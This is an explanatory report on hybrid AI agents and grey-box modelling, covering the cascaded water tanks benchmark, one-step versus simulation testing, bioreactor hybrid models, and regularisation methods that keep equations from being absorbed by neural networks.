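# Hybrid AI agents with transparent goals and constraints and learned perception and skills

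## White, grey and black box models and the parts of an agent

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a robot arm that clears a table and a language model that books travel through other programs. Today's most capable agents get their abilities from machine learning, which stores what it learns in millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. In a hybrid agent, people write the goals and the limits on behaviour in a form that others can read and check, and machine learning supplies the rest, such as recognising and gripping objects.

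Mixing written and learned parts is older than present-day AI. For decades, engineers who model motors, tanks and aircraft have had to decide how much of a model to derive from physics and how much to fit to measurements. They call the results white, grey and black boxes, and these terms and some of the cautions that come with them are useful for agents.

### Building models from measurements

System identification is the engineering field that builds models of dynamic systems from measured inputs and outputs. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, name four ingredients. The first is the measured data. The second is a set of candidate models, typically one formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. The third is a criterion of fit for choosing among the candidates. A common one is the sum of the squared differences between the measured output and the model's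 output, and a computer searches for the parameter values that minimize it. The fourth is validation, in which the engineer tests the model on fresh data that cover the intended use and asks, "Does it solve our problem?" Often it does not, and the engineer goes back for a different set of candidates or a better experiment.

Sometimes no candidate model in the set can represent the real system. The result is structural model error, which more data cannot remove. Schoukens and Ljung regard this error as often unavoidable for nonlinear systems, whose response is not proportional to their input.

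Validation results also depend on how hard the test is. In one-step prediction, the model receives all the true measurements so far and predicts only the next one. In free-running simulation, it predicts a whole sequence of measurements from its own earlier predictions. A model that does well at one-step prediction can fail completely at simulation. If the measurements are close enough together in time, even a very simple model will often predict the next one well.

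### From snow-white to pit-black

In a white-box model, the equations and the numbers all come from known principles. A black-box model is a flexible formula that engineers fit to data, and its inner parameters have no stated meaning. A grey-box model takes some of its structure from known principles and the rest from data. In *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification*, Aguirre (2019) distinguishes black from grey boxes by the information available to the builder. The builder of a black box has only measurements, while the builder of a grey box also has other information, such as a known symmetry of the system. He notes that some authors use "grey box" only for estimating the constants in an equation from physics, but this report uses the wider meaning.

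On that meaning grey covers a great deal, so Schoukens and Ljung divide the range into shades.

| Shade | What comes from knowledge of the system | What comes from data |
|---|---|---|
| Snow-white | All the equations and all the constants | Nothing |
| Off-white | All the equations | Some physical constants |
| Smoke-grey | Rough physical reasoning about which quantities matter, and in what form | The relation between those quantities |
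| Steel-grey | The conditions under which the system behaves differently, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude | A simple linear model for each condition |
| Slate-grey | A plausible chain of blocks, such as a linear system followed by a sensor that distorts its output | The contents of the blocks |
| Black | Little or nothing | A flexible function, such as a neural network |
| Pit-black | Little or nothing | The raw record itself, which the model searches for similar past cases |

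Their example of smoke-grey is an immersion heater in a tank of water. The input is the voltage across the heater and the output is the temperature of the water. A linear model from voltage to temperature will fail because electrical power heats the water, and power is proportional to the square of the voltage. If the engineer squares the voltage first, a linear model works. Ljung's rule for this kind of work, in *Approaches to Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, is that it should require only high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes.

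The same heater can illustrate the neighbouring shades. For an off-white model the engineer writes out the whole heat balance,

C · dT/dt = V²/R − k(T − T_room)

where T is the temperature of the water, V the voltage, R the resistance of the heater, C the heat needed to warm the tank by one degree, and k the rate at which the tank loses heat to the room. C and R are easy to look up or measure. The value of k depends on insulation and draughts, so it has to come from the data. A pit-black model would contain no equation at all. It would search the log for the moment when voltage and temperature were most like the present ones, and predict whatever came next.

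A whiter model is not always better. Industry prefers physical models, according to Schoukens and Ljung, but they can be very expensive to build and too slow for real-time control. Black boxes are simple to use, but they reflect the data used to build them, so nobody should trust them far outside the conditions of the experiment.

Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, give several reasons for building known physics into a learned model even where a plain neural network would fit the data. The model will probably do better on new cases, it may need fewer measurements, and the engineer can use existing mathematical guarantees about how the controlled system will behave. Known physics also helps with diagnosis, because when a controller that relies on a black box malfunctions, the cause is often unclear and the designer resorts to trial and error.

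An equation that people can read can also mislead them. Schoukens and Ljung warn that any deficiency in the physics of an off-white model may corrupt the estimates of its constants. If the heat balance above leaves out evaporation, for example, the fitting procedure will adjust k to account for the missing heat loss, and k will no longer measure what its label describes.

### Five parts of an agent

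An agent needs more than a model of a physical system, and it helps to divide it into five parts. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. The world model predicts the results of possible actions. The goal determines how the agent's choices are scored. Constraints are conditions that its actions must meet, whatever their score. Skills carry out the chosen action, such as closing a gripper around a cup.

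Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) divides an agent differently, into six modules. It counts breaking a hard-coded behavioural rule as a form of "discomfort", alongside damage to the agent. Separating goals from constraints matters because an agent can trade one cost off against another, but it cannot trade off a true constraint.

*TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot that moves objects around on a table. Its design shows one way to divide the parts of an agent. In the paper's running example, the robot is told to "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", and the table also holds other snacks and a can of Sprite.

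Trained networks do nearly all the perception. One estimates depth from a pair of camera images, another outlines the objects, and a vision-language model, which is a network that takes both pictures and text, names them. The exception is a small hand-written routine that finds the table by looking for the dominant flat surface. The goal is a formula in which On(a, b) means that object a should end up on b. For this instruction, the formula specifies that the right-hand packet should end up on the right-hand tray and the left-hand packet on the left-hand one. People chose the form of the formula and the vision-language model fills in the names, so the goal is readable but its content comes from a trained network.

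The world model consists of written rules for the effects of picking up and putting down objects, and the shapes that perception has supplied. A planning program searches through sequences of these actions. The can blocks every grip on one packet, so the planner also considers longer sequences that move the can first. The constraints are also explicit: the arm must not collide with anything, objects must rest stably, and the joints have a limited range. The skills are mixed, since a learned network proposes most of the grips and a conventional controller follows the planned path.

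Almost any of these choices could be reversed. A factory robot that lifts the same box from the same spot all day needs hardly any learned perception, because an engineer can specify where the box is. At the opposite extreme, an end-to-end policy is a single network that maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. It has no separate component for goals or limits, and follows them only to the extent that training has made it tend to. Partly learned designs can share this trait. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), a paper on robot control, notes that fully learned controllers handle constraints only implicitly, even when perception is a separate module.

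Shen and colleagues compared their robot with an end-to-end policy trained on 350 hours of demonstrations. Their robot had a higher average success rate, even though it used no robot training data. They could also trace its failures to particular modules, and found that most came from unstable grips. The robot looks at the scene only once, before carrying out its plan, so it cannot correct for an object that slips.

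### Interfaces

The interface between two parts consists of the quantities that one passes to the other and the assumptions each makes about them. In the table robot, perception passes shapes, grips and names to the planner, which treats them as correct. By default, the software encloses each object in a shape without hollows, which makes a banana bulkier than it is, but this error is on the safe side for avoiding collisions. A wrong name would be worse. If the vision-language model mistook the Goldfish crackers for the peanut butter ones, the robot would deliver the wrong packet even though the planner had made no mistake.

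NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a faulty interface between two programs. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), a program on the ground recorded the effect of small thruster firings in pound-seconds. The navigation software treated the numbers as newton-seconds, the unit the interface document required, and so underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45. The errors built up over the nine-month flight. Navigators had aimed to pass 226 kilometres above the planet at the closest point. The board later estimated that the figure was 57 kilometres, below the minimum of about 80 that the craft could survive.

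None of that software was learned, engineers could read the code on both sides, and the file had a written specification. In a safety bulletin on the accident, NASA (2009) reported that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the specification properly, and that the board had found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing.

Learned controllers have the same weakness. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), a paper on catching tumbling objects in space, reports that modular controllers do well within each sub-task but tend to accumulate errors at the boundaries, where the assumptions of adjacent modules meet. A single policy has no such boundaries, but it can be substantially harder to train.

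### Three senses of "transparent"

"White box" used to describe where a model came from. In *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, Boos, Mälzer and colleagues point out that the term now increasingly describes whether a person can understand the model, and that a model can have one property without the other. A large simulation of the stresses in a bridge may follow from physics and still be too complicated for anyone to follow, while a decision tree, a branching list of yes-or-no questions, may come entirely from data and be easy to read. "Transparent" is no more precise, since people use it to mean at least three different things.

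"White box" can mean readable rules that run as written. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) give a usable test in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of programs that AI systems write for machines in the physical world. They count something as a program if a computer can execute it and people can edit it independently of the model that produced it. A bare statement of a goal or constraint that a planner then acts on, such as the formula On(a, b), qualifies. A page of instructions in English does not, since an agent has to interpret it before anything runs. The line "Keep away from the stove" in a language model's instructions is readable, but its effect depends on the learned part that interprets it.

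It can also mean a learned part with human-named outputs. A person can check an output such as "cracker packet, left-hand side" against the table, and the rest of the robot acts on it, even though nobody can read off how the network arrived at it. The strictest version is the concept bottleneck, a layer of human-named quantities through which all information must pass before a decision. The names can still mislead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a quantity labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender, a fault known as leakage.

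Finally, it can mean a learned part that researchers explain afterwards, by trying to work out what a finished network is doing. Madsen and colleagues collect reasons why the explanation need not match the computation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. Its success shows that some information is present in that activity, but not that the network uses it. A model's written-out reasoning may also be plausible but have little to do with how it reached the answer. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds a competing kind of model, but the objection to probes does not depend on which product is better.

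Some researchers would object to grouping mechanistic interpretability with other explanations made after training. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes the search for real mechanisms inside a network from explanations that merely correlate with its behaviour. But even a correct account of the mechanism comes after training, and the agent would act the same way without it. The cases that follow concern readable rules and named outputs that are themselves working parts of the agent.

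### The question for the cases

It may be possible to keep an agent's goals and constraints readable while machine learning supplies the rest, but the agent might perform worse, or people might have to do the work of writing everything down. Li and colleagues find that the published comparisons favour programs over end-to-end policies when the structure of a task changes, and in several long or tightly constrained tasks. Which approach works better in many other settings remains an open question.

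The readable part of a hybrid agent may not govern what the agent does, and builders of grey-box models already face a version of this problem. *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching* (2026) holds that good forecasts are not enough, and that the modeller should also validate that the model makes meaningful use of the physics. A flexible network added to an equation may be able to fit the data by itself, in which case the equation contributes nothing. In an agent, a constraint can run exactly as written and still depend on facts that a learned part reports. If perception wrongly reports that a table is empty, a rule against collisions will allow every path across it.

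## Two water tanks modelled with and without physics

The cascaded tanks benchmark is a small laboratory rig that researchers have modelled with many mixtures of physics and learning, always from the same measurements. Two water tanks stand one above the other. A pump lifts water from a reservoir into the upper tank. The water drains through a small opening into the lower tank, then through a second opening back into the reservoir. The task is to predict the water level in the lower tank from the pump's voltage.

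A sensor reports the lower tank's level in volts. The upper tank has no sensor, so its level has to be inferred from changes in the lower tank. The benchmark supplies one recording for fitting models and another for testing them, each with 1,024 samples taken four seconds apart. Each recording covers a little over an hour of pumping, which is not much data for a neural network.

The physics takes two lines. Forgione and Piga (2021), in *Continuous-time system identification with neural networks*, give the equations that follow from the conservation of water and Bernoulli's principle:

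dx₁/dt = −k₁√x₁ + k₄u

dx₂/dt = k₂√x₁ − k₃√x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the levels in the upper and lower tanks, u is the pump voltage, and the four k's are constants that depend on the pump and the size of the openings. The square roots appear because the flow through an opening is proportional to the square root of the water's depth, so four times the depth gives only twice the flow. The first equation balances the water the pump adds to the upper tank against the water that drains out of it. The second balances the water entering the lower tank from the upper one against the water that drains out of the lower tank.

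When the pump runs hard for long enough, the upper tank overflows and its level stops rising, and some of the spilled water may fall straight into the lower tank. Neither equation accounts for the rims of the tanks, so the modelled level keeps rising.

### The same models under two tests

Rogers, Holmes and colleagues, in *On a Grey Box Modelling Framework for Nonlinear System Identification*, compared physics, learning and a combination of the two on these recordings. They wrote two physics models, one using only Bernoulli's principle and a better one that adds terms for losses from friction and the geometry of the rig. They call both models white boxes, but they fitted the constants to the data, so the models are off-white on Schoukens and Ljung's scale.

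The black-box model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value by weighing similar past cases. Its inputs were recent pump voltages and recent water levels in the lower tank. The grey-box model combined the Gaussian process with the physics.

Their score is a normalised mean squared error, where lower is better. The usual version divides the average squared error by the variance of the measured level and multiplies by 100, so a model that always predicted the average level would score 100.

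| Model | One-step prediction | Free-running simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Better physics model | – | 1.78 |
| Black box | 0.0565 | 4.62 |
| Best grey box | 0.0442 | 0.82 |

The physics model has no one-step score because it runs from the pump voltage and the starting levels, without using later measurements.

The black box's error is about 80 times larger in free-running simulation than in one-step prediction. In simulation it is the least accurate model, much worse than two equations with a few correction terms. An engineer who saw only the one-step scores would miss this, because on those scores the black box does very well and adding physics hardly improves it.

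In *Black- and white-box approaches for cascaded tanks benchmark system identification*, Giordano and Sjöberg (2018) found the same pattern with simpler models. Linear black-box models predicted well, but good simulation needed a fairly precise description of the nonlinear effects.

### Why a good one-step model can fail on its own

This is partly because the samples are only four seconds apart, so a model that merely repeated the last reading would pass the one-step test.

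Small errors also accumulate. Suppose that a model adds a new error of 0.01 V at every step and carries over 99% of the error it already had. In one-step prediction the true level wipes out the old error each time, and the model is never wrong by more than 0.01 V. In simulation the error after n + 1 steps is

eₙ₊₁ = 0.99eₙ + 0.01

which reaches 0.63 V after 100 steps, or less than seven minutes, and heads towards 1 V. If the model carried over 101% of the old error instead, the error would grow without limit. The one-step scores of the two models would be the same.

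The unmeasured upper tank adds to the problem. The second equation can be solved for the upper level if the lower level and its rate of change are known, so a few recent measurements of the lower tank contain a good deal of information about the upper one. The black box receives new measurements at every step in one-step prediction, but only at the start of a simulation. After that, it has to track the upper level without them, which its training never required.

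Training on measured levels is also a problem. Rogers and colleagues point out that they trained their black box mainly for one-step prediction, since its training inputs were always measured past levels. They add that the Gaussian process assumes noise-free inputs, but real sensor readings are noisy.

Forgione and Piga isolated the effect of noise in a simulated electrical circuit. They measured fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average. They first trained a network on noisy data to predict one step ahead. When it simulated the circuit, it scored 0.73 for the voltage and 0.03 for the current. When they instead trained it to simulate stretches of 64 steps, it scored 0.99 and 0.98. One-step training did just as well with noise-free data, so noise caused the low scores.

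One-step training sometimes works. In *Baseline Results for Selected Nonlinear System Identification Benchmarks*, Champneys, Beintema and colleagues (2024) tested ten standard methods on the tanks without tailoring them to the problem, and scored them only in free-running simulation. Three of their nonlinear models predicted the next level from recent voltages and levels. The polynomial version had a typical error of 0.41 V, better than any linear model. The Gaussian process version had an error of 0.62 V, slightly worse than the best linear model. The small neural network version had an error of 2.04 V, about as bad as always predicting the average.

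One-step prediction is still the right test for an alarm that compares each reading with the expected one, because the alarm always has the latest measurement. But predicting the water levels half an hour ahead requires a simulation.

### Two ways to combine physics with a learner

Rogers and colleagues tried two designs for the grey box. In the more obvious one, the Gaussian process learns to predict the difference between the physics model's prediction and the measured level, and this difference is added to the physics model's prediction to give the final answer. In the other design, the physics model's outputs, including an estimate of the level in the upper tank, become extra inputs to the Gaussian process, alongside the voltages and levels.

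The second design did much better. Rogers and colleagues suspect that the physics model was already so accurate that its remaining errors were mostly noise. The extra inputs, by contrast, gave the Gaussian process a fuller description of the rig's state. The estimate for the upper tank probably matters most, since no sensor provides it. The physics model also runs from the pump voltage alone, so the learner's accumulating errors cannot affect it, which gives the learner a steady reference in a long simulation.

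Using the physics as one input among several makes the model harder to read, a drawback Rogers and colleagues do not discuss. When a learner only adds a correction to the physics, anyone can plot the correction and see how far the final answer departs from the physics. If the physics is instead an input, the prediction may match it closely in some conditions and not depend on it at all in others, so people can still read the equations but the prediction does not have to satisfy them.

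Better physics also improved the combined model, as the grey box built on the friction model beat the one built on Bernoulli's principle alone. The friction model on its own also beat the grey box with the simpler physics, so for these tanks, adding a few terms to the equations helped more than adding a learner to poor equations. Rogers and colleagues take the learner's success as a sign that the physics is still incomplete. If the physical model's remaining errors were pure noise, no learner could have reduced them, so a better physical model is presumably possible.

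### What later models achieved

Researchers have since greatly reduced the error of learned models, partly by training them on simulation instead of one-step prediction. *Continuous-time identification of dynamic state-space models by deep subspace encoding* (Beintema, Schoukens and Tóth, 2022) uses a method called a subspace encoder. One network estimates the system's hidden state from a few recent measurements. A second network simulates the next 30 steps from that estimate, and training reduces the error over all 30. The second network computes the next state directly in the original, discrete-time version, while in the continuous-time version it computes the state's rate of change and a standard numerical routine adds up the changes.

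Other groups build physics into the structure of the network. Moradi, Beintema and colleagues (2025), in *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks with Output Error Noise Models*, constrain their model so that it can store energy, lose it or receive it from the input, but cannot create it. The learned model is therefore stable by construction. *PH-Symb* (2026) fits a dense and an interpretable version of this energy-based type of model, and uses the fact that the tanks' equations contain square roots.

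*Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (Saiapin and Batselier, 2026) reproduces results from the benchmark's official website, including an error of 0.221 V for a grey-box neural network. The table below gives typical root-mean-square errors in free-running simulation of the test recording.

| Model | Test error in volts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.59 | Champneys and colleagues |
| LSTM, a standard network with a memory | 0.49 | Champneys and colleagues |
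| Subspace encoder, discrete time | 0.37 at best, 0.97 on average | Beintema and colleagues |
| Subspace encoder, continuous time | 0.22 at best, 0.30 on average | Beintema and colleagues |
| Energy-based network | 0.28 | Moradi and colleagues |
| Grey-box network | 0.221 | Saiapin and Batselier |
| Physics combined with a Gaussian process | 0.18 to 0.19 | Forgione and Piga; Champneys and colleagues |

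The two rows for subspace encoders show how much the results depend on a model's random starting values. Beintema and colleagues trained 17 copies of the continuous-time model that differed only in those values. In later comparisons, Champneys and colleagues list 0.306 V, which is close to the average, while Moradi and colleagues list the best result, 0.22 V. Both list the best result for the discrete-time version.

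Beintema and colleagues also tried a neural ODE, another black box that learns rates of change. The best of their 24 runs reached 0.18 V, matching the best grey box, but the average was 0.33 V. An engineer without access to the test recording could not reliably identify the best run.

The comparisons also differ in how they use the data. Beintema and colleagues used the first half of the test recording to decide when to stop training, then scored the model on the whole recording. They say that most of the methods they compare with used the whole recording for both purposes. Moradi and colleagues also warn that the splits vary between methods. Differences of a few hundredths of a volt in the table are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

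Forgione and Piga credit the 0.18 V in the bottom row to Rogers and colleagues and say the model accounts for overflow explicitly. However, Rogers and colleagues mention terms for friction and geometry but none for overflow. The figure of 0.18 V does look right. Forgione and Piga report one model with an error of 0.40 V and an R² of 0.96, which implies that the test level has a standard deviation of about 2 V. The grey box's normalised score of 0.82 then comes to about 0.18 V, the physics model's 1.78 to about 0.27 V, and the black box's 4.62 to about 0.43 V. The grey box described as having explicit overflow is therefore probably the one in the first comparison, and the learner may have handled the overflow.

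On this rig, writing physics into the model did not reduce accuracy. Most of the best models include physics, and a purely physical model with an error of about 0.27 V still beats many of the networks. But the advantage has narrowed. A good black-box model with an average error of 0.30 V requires no knowledge of openings or friction, and the same code can also model a motor.

### Structural error and missing experience

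The linear model in the table has structural model error. Doubling its input always doubles its response, which is not true of the tanks, so another thousand hours of pumping data would not remove the error.

The choice of nonlinear terms also matters. *Non-intrusive nonlinear reduced-order modeling with variable projection* (2026) represented the tanks with a model limited to squares and products of its variables, but the results were disappointing. The paper suggests that such terms are not sufficient for this process and that higher-degree polynomials, and especially neural networks, seem better suited.

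The two square-root equations have a structural error too, because they omit the tanks' rims. No values of k₁ to k₄ will make the level stop at the top of a tank. Fitting the constants to a recording that includes overflow will also skew them for ordinary flow, just as a missing evaporation term skewed the heater's k.

A flexible network can avoid most structural error, but it can also overfit when it has little training data. The network that Forgione and Piga trained had an error of 0.08 V on the training recording and 0.33 V on the test recording. The physics model of Rogers and colleagues fitted the training recording less well, with an error of roughly 0.2 V, but did better on the test recording. A model that does badly on both recordings probably has the wrong form, while one that does badly only on the test recording has probably overfitted.

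Forgione and Piga saw that their network's largest errors came near the end of the test, when the level was close to 2 V, a condition that the training recording did not contain. Extrapolating a black box carries this risk because nothing in the training had determined what the network would do at 2 V. The square-root law, however, applies at 2 V with the same constants as at 6 V.

Grey boxes share some of this weakness. In the experiments of Rogers and colleagues, the stretches that the black box simulated worst also contributed most to the grey box's error. Physical equations can also fail when extrapolated. The square-root equations are as misleading as any network when the water level is above the rim, and nothing in them indicates when it gets there.

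### A language-model agent chooses the model

In all of this work, a person chose the type of model. In *ASIA*, Piga and Forgione (2026) gave that choice to a language-model agent, the coding program Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. The agent received a plain-English description of the tanks and a suggestion to explore physics-based and hybrid models. It could rewrite the model and the training code but not the scoring code. In each round it proposed a change, ran it and read the score.

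The program scored each model using only the training recording. It trained the model on one half, tested it in free-running simulation on the other, and then swapped the halves. The agent began with a very small recurrent network, which had a normalised error of 0.681. A larger LSTM reduced the error to 0.430. The agent then tried a network whose internal values tend to decay over time, much as the water level in a leaking tank does, and the error fell to 0.250. It tried alternatives in the ten remaining rounds, including grey-box equations, but none did better. The final model combined two copies of the decaying network and had an error of 0.298 V on the test recording.

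That is close to the average for the continuous-time encoder, and Piga and Forgione describe it as in line with the best published results. It is weak evidence against grey boxes, however, because the agent divided ten rounds among them and several other families of model, and grey boxes built by hand have reached 0.22 V and below. The winning model also drew on physics. The water level in a draining tank tends to decay, and the agent built that tendency into the network's form without writing an equation that anyone could check.

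On a second problem, the flight of a very small drone, the same agent made more use of written physics. Its network predicted only changes in velocity and rotation, and the agent calculated position and orientation from these with standard kinematic formulas. It also gave the network the squares of the motor speeds as inputs, because thrust depends on the square, just as the immersion heater's voltage was squared. Over half-second predictions, the accumulated errors were smaller than those of an earlier model that added a learned correction to the drone's equations.

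Piga and Forgione acknowledge weaknesses in the method. The program logged test scores during the search, and although the agent was told not to use them, they may have influenced its reasoning. The agent could also draw on published work by researchers who had seen the same test recording. People can inspect all the code the agent wrote, but the sequence of decisions that led to the final model is hard to analyse, and another run might produce a different model.

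### From tanks to agents

An agent's world model makes predictions, as the tank equations do, so the same lessons about testing apply. A planner that looks 100 steps ahead relies on a chain of 100 predictions from the model, so a good one-step score is weak evidence of good plans. The same gap between one-step scores and planning quality appears when planners for self-driving cars must handle situations created by their own earlier decisions.

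Unlike the square-root law, which describes what water does, a goal prescribes what should happen, so no measurement can show it to be false. Suppose that an agent controls the pump and its goal is to hold the lower tank at 6 V. If the level settles at 5 V, the measurement shows that the agent has failed, not that 6 V was the wrong target. The goal may still be a bad one, perhaps because 6 V is more than anyone downstream needs, but people discover that by looking at the consequences and deciding that they do not like them, a decision that cannot be checked against a test recording.

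Grey-box modelling lets data correct the written part of a model, which is dangerous when that part is a goal or a constraint. For example, a rule might say that the upper tank must never overflow. If human operators let it overflow one day in twenty in the logged data, a fitting program will treat the rule as a description that is right 95% of the time and loosen it to match.

Most constraints, however, include a factual claim that should be tested against data. To enforce a rule against overflow, somebody has to write something like "switch off the pump when the upper level reaches 10 V". Treating overflow as unacceptable is a decision, but the 10 V threshold is a claim about the tank, and an overflow below 10 V would disprove it. This rig also has no sensor for the upper level, so the agent would have to estimate it from the pump voltage and the lower tank's level. If the estimate were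 too low, the pump would keep running while the upper tank overflowed.

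## A neural network added to a known model

One of the earliest hybrids of equations and a neural network modeled a fermentation tank. In *A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling*, Psichogios and Ungar (1992) used equations for what engineers already understood about the tank and a small network for the one quantity they didn't understand.

The tank was a fed-batch bioreactor, a vessel in which microbes grow on a nutrient such as sugar while a pump adds more of it and nothing flows out. Tipireddy, Perdikaris and colleagues (2019), in *A comparative study of physics-informed neural network models for learning unknown dynamics*, write the equations for such a reactor as

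dX/dt = μX − (F/V)X

dS/dt = −k₁μX + (F/V)(S_in − S)

dV/dt = F

X is the concentration of microbes, S the concentration of sugar and V the volume of liquid. F is the rate at which the pump adds feed, S_in is the concentration of sugar in the feed, and k₁ is the amount of sugar needed to make one unit of microbes. In the first two equations, the first term describes growth and the second describes the effect of the incoming feed.

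All of this is bookkeeping except for μ, the growth rate, which depends on the chemistry inside the cells. Textbooks give approximate formulas for it, such as the Monod formula, in which growth speeds up with more sugar and then levels off, and the Haldane formula, in which growth slows down again when there is too much sugar. If the engineer doesn't trust either formula, a neural network can compute μ from the state of the tank.

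No sensor measures μ, so the network can't be trained on measured values of it. Instead, a computer runs the equations with the network's μ, compares the resulting concentrations with the measured ones, and works back through the equations to find how each number in the network should change. *From Shallow to Deep Bioprocess Hybrid Modeling* (2023), a review of 185 papers, credits Psichogios and Ungar with introducing this way of training.

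The bookkeeping holds whatever the network does. The sugar in the tank is SV, and the sugar that has gone into making microbes is k₁XV. Adding the two and using the equations above gives

d(SV + k₁XV)/dt = F·S_in

The growth rate has cancelled out, so a badly trained network can get the speed of growth wrong but cannot make the model create sugar from nothing. It could still output a negative μ, which would turn microbes back into sugar in the model, so engineers sometimes also require such rates to be positive.

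The hybrid interpolated and extrapolated much more accurately than a network that had to learn the whole process, and it needed significantly fewer training examples. However, the data were synthetic, and according to the review, two conventional estimation methods did better than the hybrid when a detailed model of the process was available and worse when that model was incomplete or unreliable.

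Tipireddy and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a simulated reactor that followed the Haldane formula. Networks that learned only μ were much more accurate than networks that learned all three rates of change. One network that learned all three quickly accumulated errors when it ran on its own, as the black-box models of the water tanks did.

### Serial and parallel hybrids

The 1992 model is a serial hybrid, in which the network supplies a quantity that the equations use. In a parallel hybrid, the equations give a complete prediction and the network adds a correction to it. According to the review, engineers usually build a parallel hybrid by fitting the equations first, then examining the remaining errors and training a network on them only if they contain more than noise.

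Some models use both arrangements. Thompson and Kramer (1994), in *Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks*, modelled penicillin production with a Monod-type formula for the growth rate, a network that corrected the formula, and mass-balance equations that used the corrected rate. Where there were no training data, the prediction followed the simple formula. This is consistent with the type of network they chose, whose output typically falls towards zero far from its training data.

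In the same year, Schubert and colleagues used real data on baker's yeast. They wrote rules to decide under which conditions the network's output was reliable, rather than relying on that output to shrink away from the training data. The review describes their study as the first to point out that a hybrid needs such monitoring outside its training data.

A correction can also multiply a formula instead of adding to it. Lovelett, Avalos and Kevrekidis (2019), in *Partial observations and conservation laws*, prefer this for cell growth because biologists commonly multiply the factors that slow growth. They also criticize earlier hybrids for assuming that the growth rate depends only on quantities in the balance equations. If microbes respond to light, for example, their growth also depends on unmeasured proteins inside the cells. Lovelett et al. therefore give the network the recent history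 of the measurements, from which it can infer some of the missing information.

### How the network can take over

In a parallel hybrid, the rate of change of the system's state x is a sum,

dx/dt = f(x) = f_phy(x) + f_aug(x)

where f_phy is the part in equations and f_aug is the network's part. Training compares only the sum with the data. Take any expression g that the equations could contain, subtract it from one part and add it to the other:

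f = (f_phy − g) + (f_aug + g)

Different splits between f_phy and the network can give exactly the same predictions, so we cannot tell from the data which split is right. In the extreme case, f_phy is zero and the network produces the entire prediction.

For example, suppose that gravity contributes −sin θ to the acceleration of a pendulum at angle θ. A hybrid could end up with −0.5 sin θ in its equation and the other half in its network. It would fit the training data perfectly, but anyone who read the equation would think gravity was half as strong as it is. Outside the training data, half of gravity would depend on the network's output, which could be wrong there, while the full sine formula would still hold. This problem arises when both parts train together. If the engineer fixes the equations before training the network, the network can only learn the difference between the equations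 and the data.

An agent that scores its plans by adding a learned cost to a written one has the same weakness. Suppose a written rule adds 10 to the cost of driving on the pavement, and after training the learned part subtracts 10 from it. The rule still runs as written but no longer affects what the agent does.

### Penalising the size of the network's part

Yin and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2021 called APHYNITY. Of all the splits that fit the data, it selects the one with the smallest network part. Richter and Kilbertus (2026), in *OrthoReg*, give a simplified version in which training minimises

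‖f − f_phy − f_aug‖² + λ‖f_aug‖²

Here ‖·‖² is the average squared size over the training data, and λ determines how heavily the network's part counts against the model. To see why this works, hold the equations fixed and let r = f − f_phy be what they leave unexplained. The best network part is then r/(1 + λ), and the total cost is

λ/(1 + λ) · ‖f − f_phy‖²

This depends only on how well the equations fit by themselves, so the minimum is the ordinary least-squares fit, the same one the engineer would get without a network. The equations explain as much of the data as they can, and the network fits only the remainder.

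Least squares also guarantees that this remainder has no overlap with any term in the equations. The overlap of two functions is the average of their product over the training data. If the remainder overlapped with a term, changing that term's coefficient would improve the fit.

The argument depends on the engineer knowing which terms belong in the equations and being able to fit their coefficients freely, but often nobody knows the terms. In sparse fitting, the engineer lists many candidates, such as sin θ, cos θ and θ², and adds a penalty proportional to the size of each coefficient. The penalty removes useless terms and leaves a short equation, but it also shrinks the coefficients of the terms that belong there. If the model includes a network, the network can fit part of the effect that the shrunken terms no longer capture.

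Richter and Kilbertus show this with a system that needs no network at all, because it is the sum of two candidate terms, f = φ₁ + φ₂. The terms have unit size and do not overlap, so each can be treated separately. Let the sparsity penalty be 0.2 and λ be 1. If the equation gives a term the weight w, the network supplies half of the missing 1 − w, and the cost for that term is

½(1 − w)² + 0.2w

The slope of this loss, −(1 − w) + 0.2, is zero at w = 0.8. The equation therefore contains 0.8 of each term, the network supplies 0.1, and 0.1 remains unexplained. The loss is 0.18 with this split and would be 0.20 with the true weight of 1.

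The same calculation with other settings gives the following results for each term.

| Training method | Weight in the equation | Supplied by the network | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free coefficients, size penalty 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse fit, no network | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| Sparse fit, size penalty 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sparse fit, size penalty 0.1 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Sparse fit, overlap penalty 100 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

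Adding a network made the equation less accurate. The equation's weights fell from 0.90 to 0.80, even though it was missing no physics. With a weaker penalty on the network, both terms disappeared from the equation and the network made the whole prediction.

### Penalising overlap

The last row of the table uses the method that Richter and Kilbertus propose, OrthoReg, which replaces the penalty on size with

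ρ · Σⱼ ⟨f_aug, φⱼ⟩²

The angle brackets stand for the overlap between the network's part and candidate term φⱼ, and ρ is the strength of the penalty. If ρ is 1, the example gives exactly the same result as a size penalty of 1. The overlap penalty's advantage is that the engineer can make it large. A size penalty of 100 would block almost everything the network could supply, including forces that the equations lack. In the example, an overlap penalty of 100 blocks only what the equations could already express.

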